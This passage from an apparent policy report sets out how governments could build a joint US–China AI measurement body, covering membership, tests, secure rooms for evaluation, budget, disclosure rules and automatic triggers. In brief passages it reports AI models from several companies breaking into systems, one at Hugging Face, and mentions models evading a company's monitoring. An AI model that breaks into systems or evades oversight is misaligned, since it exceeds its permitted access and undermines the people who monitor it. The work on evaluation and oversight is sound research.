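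Others fear that restraint would let China catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt, estimates that if the United States paused, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against the United States pausing alone. It is weaker against a limit that binds both countries, and weaker still against joint tests of models that are already public.

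Doing neither can also work if the danger shrinks for other reasons, as it did when British sulphur emissions fell. But relying on such luck is risky, because sulphur emissions in Turkey and Yugoslavia rose over the same years, and developers are trying to make AI more capable.

### What would make waiting reasonable or reckless?

Whether binding commitments should wait depends on what a limit would cost and whether the harm might arrive before the evidence. Suppose scientists need a year to find out whether a danger is real and put the chance at 10 per cent. A limit would cost 10 units for the year and prevent the harm, which would cost 1,000 units. Governments could lift the limit if the danger turned out not to be real.

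Acting now costs 10. If *h* is the chance that a real danger causes the harm within the year, waiting has an expected cost of

$$0.1\times h\times 1000=100h$$

Waiting therefore has the lower expected loss only if *h* is below 10 per cent. If the harm meant a loss of 10,000 units, *h* would have to be below 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *h* for AI with any confidence, but the calculation shows why the answer can differ from one commitment to another.

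A ban on using AI to make biological weapons places very little burden on legitimate users, and so does a duty to report serious incidents. Governments have little to gain by delaying either until they have better measurements. A ceiling on frontier training could be a heavy burden, so there is more reason to find out first whether it would limit the right thing. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely within the next year or two will still find that delay reckless.

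The calculation also assumes that governments can undo a limit but cannot undo the harm. Kolstad and Ulph point out that with climate change both can be hard to reverse, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries and countries cannot easily recover money spent on equipment to cut emissions. With AI, a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a government might also keep restrictions for its own purposes after the danger has passed, which is why Finke's question about how limits end matters.

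Climate change moves far more slowly than AI, yet O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006) reported in *Learning and climate change* a clear consensus that the prospect of learning more was no reason to postpone emissions cuts. Their group included Kolstad and Ulph, whose model shows how learning can harm a treaty.

Waiting is easiest to defend when governments have set a date, paid for the research and said in advance which findings would lead them to act. Without those conditions, opponents of a limit can always ask for another study. The American acid rain research programme had plenty of money and a ten-year deadline, but no finding would have obliged Congress to vote.

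## How could a joint AI measurement body be built?

Governments that wanted a joint measurement body would first have to choose its members, because the members would decide what it measures, how much access it has, who pays for it, who reads the results and what happens when a result is bad.

### Who should belong?

The smallest body would have two members, the United States and China, which hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Two governments can settle a procedure faster than twenty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that they start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

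But a two-member body would end as soon as either member left, and it would have nobody neutral to settle a disputed result. Researchers at a workshop of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 per cent of the time in treaties between two states, while an international institution did it 47 per cent of the time in treaties with more members.

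OpenAI has suggested several forms of wider international cooperation. In May 2026 it supported a US-led body, with China as a member, that would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would also make AI available to countries and companies that followed its rules. By September the company wanted the world's AI safety institutes to help set standards through CAISI, the American centre, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). An undated OpenAI post, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, instead calls for sharing evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations", which seems to exclude China.

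American leadership would help keep the United States in such a group, but it would give China a reason to stay out. It would also expose the results to American politics. Officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A body that also controlled access to the technology would have trouble convincing others that its role was only to measure.

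The case for the UN rests on legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. The paper, which Norway helped fund, proposes a single roadmap with six annexes for governments to negotiate, with preparation running up to the Dialogue's May 2027 session. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers disclose. The others would cover subjects such as access to computing power and the use of AI by governments.

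However, the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The United States voted against the scientific panel that informs it. Packaging evaluation with five other subjects also means a dispute over any of them could delay evaluation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation similar to the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, especially in how it involves industry. Like the nuclear test ban, it would rely on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors after an anomaly, at a member's request or on routine visits. The proposal assumes that an AI treaty already exists. Without one, no state would have to admit inspectors, but governments could start by collecting data, much as the seismologists did.

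A club of about ten countries looks like the most practical start. It would include both leading powers and several countries that already run testing institutes, and its chair would come from a third country. The club could report to the UN Dialogue without needing 193 governments to approve its methods.

### What should it do first?

Rivals can lose something by working together, even on safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge four areas of joint work by four risks:

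- it could advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world
- it could help a rival to catch up or pull ahead
- it could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure
- it could let a rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
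| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols here are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification methods are ways to confirm any claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a training run used, and not only claims about treaty compliance. Two governments can agree in advance to limit what such a method reveals. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors, but only if the sensors were certified and had an agreed resolution.

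Evaluations are riskier because a technique for testing a model can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Evaluations of biological or cyber abilities may also require expert knowledge that governments want to protect. Shared computers are even riskier because a member could use them for its own projects.

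These ratings are expert judgements of risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits, and governments might learn very little from the safest work. Carnegie's preferred starting point, tests for extreme risks, would be far more informative but falls in the area where secrets are most exposed.

A joint body could separate the test procedure from the test questions. Members would first agree on how to run and report any test, then practise on harmless subjects such as mathematics or translation. Each government could then apply the same procedure to its own secret questions about weapons. The body would also need to agree early on what counts as a serious incident, because the US–China channel for incidents lacks a definition.

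Even protocols carry some risk, since states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries. This would be harder if two laboratories from different countries had to try out each procedure before the body adopted it.

### How much would companies let it see?

Outside observers could start tracking public models, chip sales and data centres immediately, but they would miss the models that companies don't release.

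Company reports can cover those models, but readers have to take the reports on trust. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified these break-ins.

Evaluators could go further by testing on site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which evaluators can study properly only from inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

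Such access is growing in the United States. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026).

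None of this would get Chinese evaluators into American companies, or American evaluators into Chinese ones, but a secure room might let them test models without that access. A developer would load its model onto an isolated computer, the evaluators would load their questions, and only the scores would come out. The developer would not see the questions, and the evaluators could not copy the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this "mutual privacy".

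A developer could still bring a weaker model than the one its staff use, and both sides would have to trust the computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers a larger version of this problem and finds that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. Verifying rules on how data centres develop and run AI would take a few years of serious effort. One scheme would need special checking devices in the data centres, plus a shared data centre, verified by every side, that could process secret data without revealing it. A secure room would be a cheap way to practise for that scheme.

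Access is only useful if it leads to good evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that outside evaluators produce useful results. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the answer by giving policymakers three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the evaluators test, and do the two match? For instance, people often cite scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to support inflated claims about how well AI can reason.

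The same mismatch can occur inside a company. An evaluator might spend a month testing a model's answers to chemistry questions and learn almost nothing about whether the model would evade the company's monitoring. Cotra observes that companies do not usually make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. The joint body could therefore ask a developer to write down its claim before a test begins, and refuse to test claims too vague to refute.

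### What would it cost?

Pay would be a large expense. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The hypothetical budget below allows $400,000 for each technical post, including overheads. That would probably attract people who care about the work, but not those who want the highest salary.

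| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 60 technical staff at $400,000 | $24 million |
| 40 other staff at $150,000 | $6 million |
| Computing power | $12 million |
| New test tasks, including people to time on them | $6 million |
| Secure rooms and equipment | $6 million |
| Reserve | $6 million |
| Total | $60 million |

Suppose ten members pay half of this in equal parts and half in proportion to their AI computing power. If *c*ᵢ is country *i*'s share of the members' combined computing power, its share of the bill is

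$$s_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}+c_i\right)$$

The table assumes that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power, China has 15 per cent and the other eight have 1.25 per cent each. The last column shows a simpler arrangement, in which the two leading powers each pay a quarter.

| Member | Share by formula | Bill by formula | Bill if the leaders pay a quarter each |
|---|---|---|---|
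| United States | 42.5% | $25.5 million | $15 million |
| China | 12.5% | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| Each of the other eight | 5.6% | $3.4 million | $3.75 million |

Under the formula, the country with the most to measure pays the most. But this would make the body depend heavily on the United States and reward any government that hid some of its chips. Equal quarters would avoid both problems, though China would pay twice as much as under the formula. If either the United States or China stopped paying, the first year's reserve would cover the missing payments for less than five months. It would take two and a half years to build a reserve that could cover them for a full year.

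Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute in 2024, or about US$7 million a year, which is less than an eighth of the hypothetical budget. Britain's initial funding for the taskforce that became its institute was larger, at £100 million.

A joint body could also be much smaller if national institutes ran the tests and a centre only compared the results, as in EMEP. Twenty staff at an average of $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. This saves money only if the national institutes can do the work. Someone who helped set up the American effort in 2023 writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* that the team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies.

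Companies could pay instead. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.03 per cent would raise the full $60 million. But a company could threaten to withhold its money after an unwelcome result. A body funded by a share of revenue would also gain as the industry it measured grew.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* favours non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so long as no single funder is indispensable. A joint body could meet these conditions if governments collected a compulsory levy, fixed the rate for several years and paid the money into a common fund.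 British industry's contribution to acid rain research suggests that companies may also find it harder to dismiss findings they helped pay for.

### Who should see the results?

The public should get the main results, along with the details that the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends disclosing. The body should also publish what access it had and which tests a developer refused. Listing a refused test next to a company's name would put some pressure on the company without revealing any secrets. To avoid giving companies a capability ranking to advertise, the body could report capability in broad bands and compare companies in detail only on safeguards.

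Member governments would all receive fuller results on subjects such as cyberattacks at the same time and in the same detail. The developer should see any weaknesses in its model first and have perhaps 30 days to fix them. Test questions and ways around safeguards would stay with the evaluators. If named staff from at least two countries held this material, nobody would have to rely on a single government's word.

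Members might want to classify results that are merely embarrassing. The body could let a member remove a dangerous detail, but it would have to say that something was removed and whether the conclusion depended on it. It should publish on dates fixed in advance, and no member should be able to delay the main result. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also asks companies to let evaluators say where they disagree with one another. Disclosing disagreements matters even more in a body of rivals, where officials may otherwise bargain over the wording until it means nothing.

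### What should a bad result set in motion?

A reliable warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, as Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* argues. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for American policy would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend remedies, without the power to approve or block a release, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A joint body would have no power to block anything either, so the duty to respond would have to fall on its members. They could promise the following in the founding agreement:

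- **A meeting.** If one laboratory finds that a model has passed an agreed level, or a member reports a serious incident, officials meet within 14 days.
- **A temporary safeguard.** If a laboratory in another country confirms the finding, the government concerned arranges an agreed safeguard for 60 days, such as delaying the model's release. The safeguard lapses unless members renew it.
- **Talks on a protocol.** If laboratories confirm two such findings within a year, talks on binding limits open within 90 days. They open at the end of the second year in any case.

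Delaying a release should require more proof than calling a meeting, because a mistaken delay does more harm. Suppose the body tests 20 harmless models a year, and each laboratory wrongly reports 5 per cent of them as past the level. One laboratory would raise a false alarm about once a year. Two laboratories whose errors are independent would both raise one about the same model only about once in 20 years. But if each laboratory catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models, both will catch only 64 per cent of them. One finding should therefore be enough for a meeting, while a delayed release should need two. If both laboratories use the same flawed test, their errors will not be independent and the second finding will add little.

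Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a good reason to make such steps automatic. Some treaties let a state demand an inspection of another state, but states tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no state has to accuse another.

Governments could break these promises, or set the levels so high that no model would reach them for years. They should review the levels every six months and publicly explain any decision to raise one. The fixed date for talks prevents researchers from postponing them indefinitely, though diplomats could adjourn the talks as soon as they open. Some developers at least accept the principle. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

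### The first 24 months

The plan below starts in January 2027. AI could change a lot in two years, so governments would be obliged to meet after a serious incident from the day they sign, long before the measurements were good. Duties that require little, such as reporting incidents, would begin before the talks at the end of the plan.

| Months | Work | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, to March 2027 | Ten governments sign a short agreement, pay for two years in advance and define a serious incident | They argue over who leads, or pledge money without paying it |
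| 4–9, to September 2027 | Laboratories agree on a test procedure, present a draft at the UN Dialogue in May, and all test the same three downloadable models | Some laboratories send no results, or nobody can explain why the scores differ |
| 10–15, to March 2028 | The body publishes quarterly figures on public models and computing power, and tries out a secure room with a downloadable model | Figures come out more than three months late, or members publish rival ones |
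| 16–21, to September 2028 | Each leading power brings one unreleased model to the secure room, and officials rehearse a trigger | Companies bring outdated models, or officials miss the 14-day deadline |
| 22–24, to December 2028 | Governments review the results and open talks on a first protocol | They commission another study and set no date for talks |

Downloadable models suit the early stages because every laboratory can test an identical copy without asking anyone's permission. They would serve the same purpose as the samples that EMEP's chemical centre sent to laboratories each year. If the laboratories could not agree on test results for these models, there would be no point in asking companies for secret ones.

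If the United States or China left, the other members should keep testing public models by the same procedure. Companies withdraw old models from sale, so a laboratory that skips a year may never be able to fill the gap. An unbroken record would also make it easier for the country that left to return.

The hardest failure to notice would be companies submitting outdated models, because the published tables would look complete even though the most capable systems had not been tested. Auditors who already work inside the companies under national rules could help by confirming that the model in the secure room is the one the company's own staff use.
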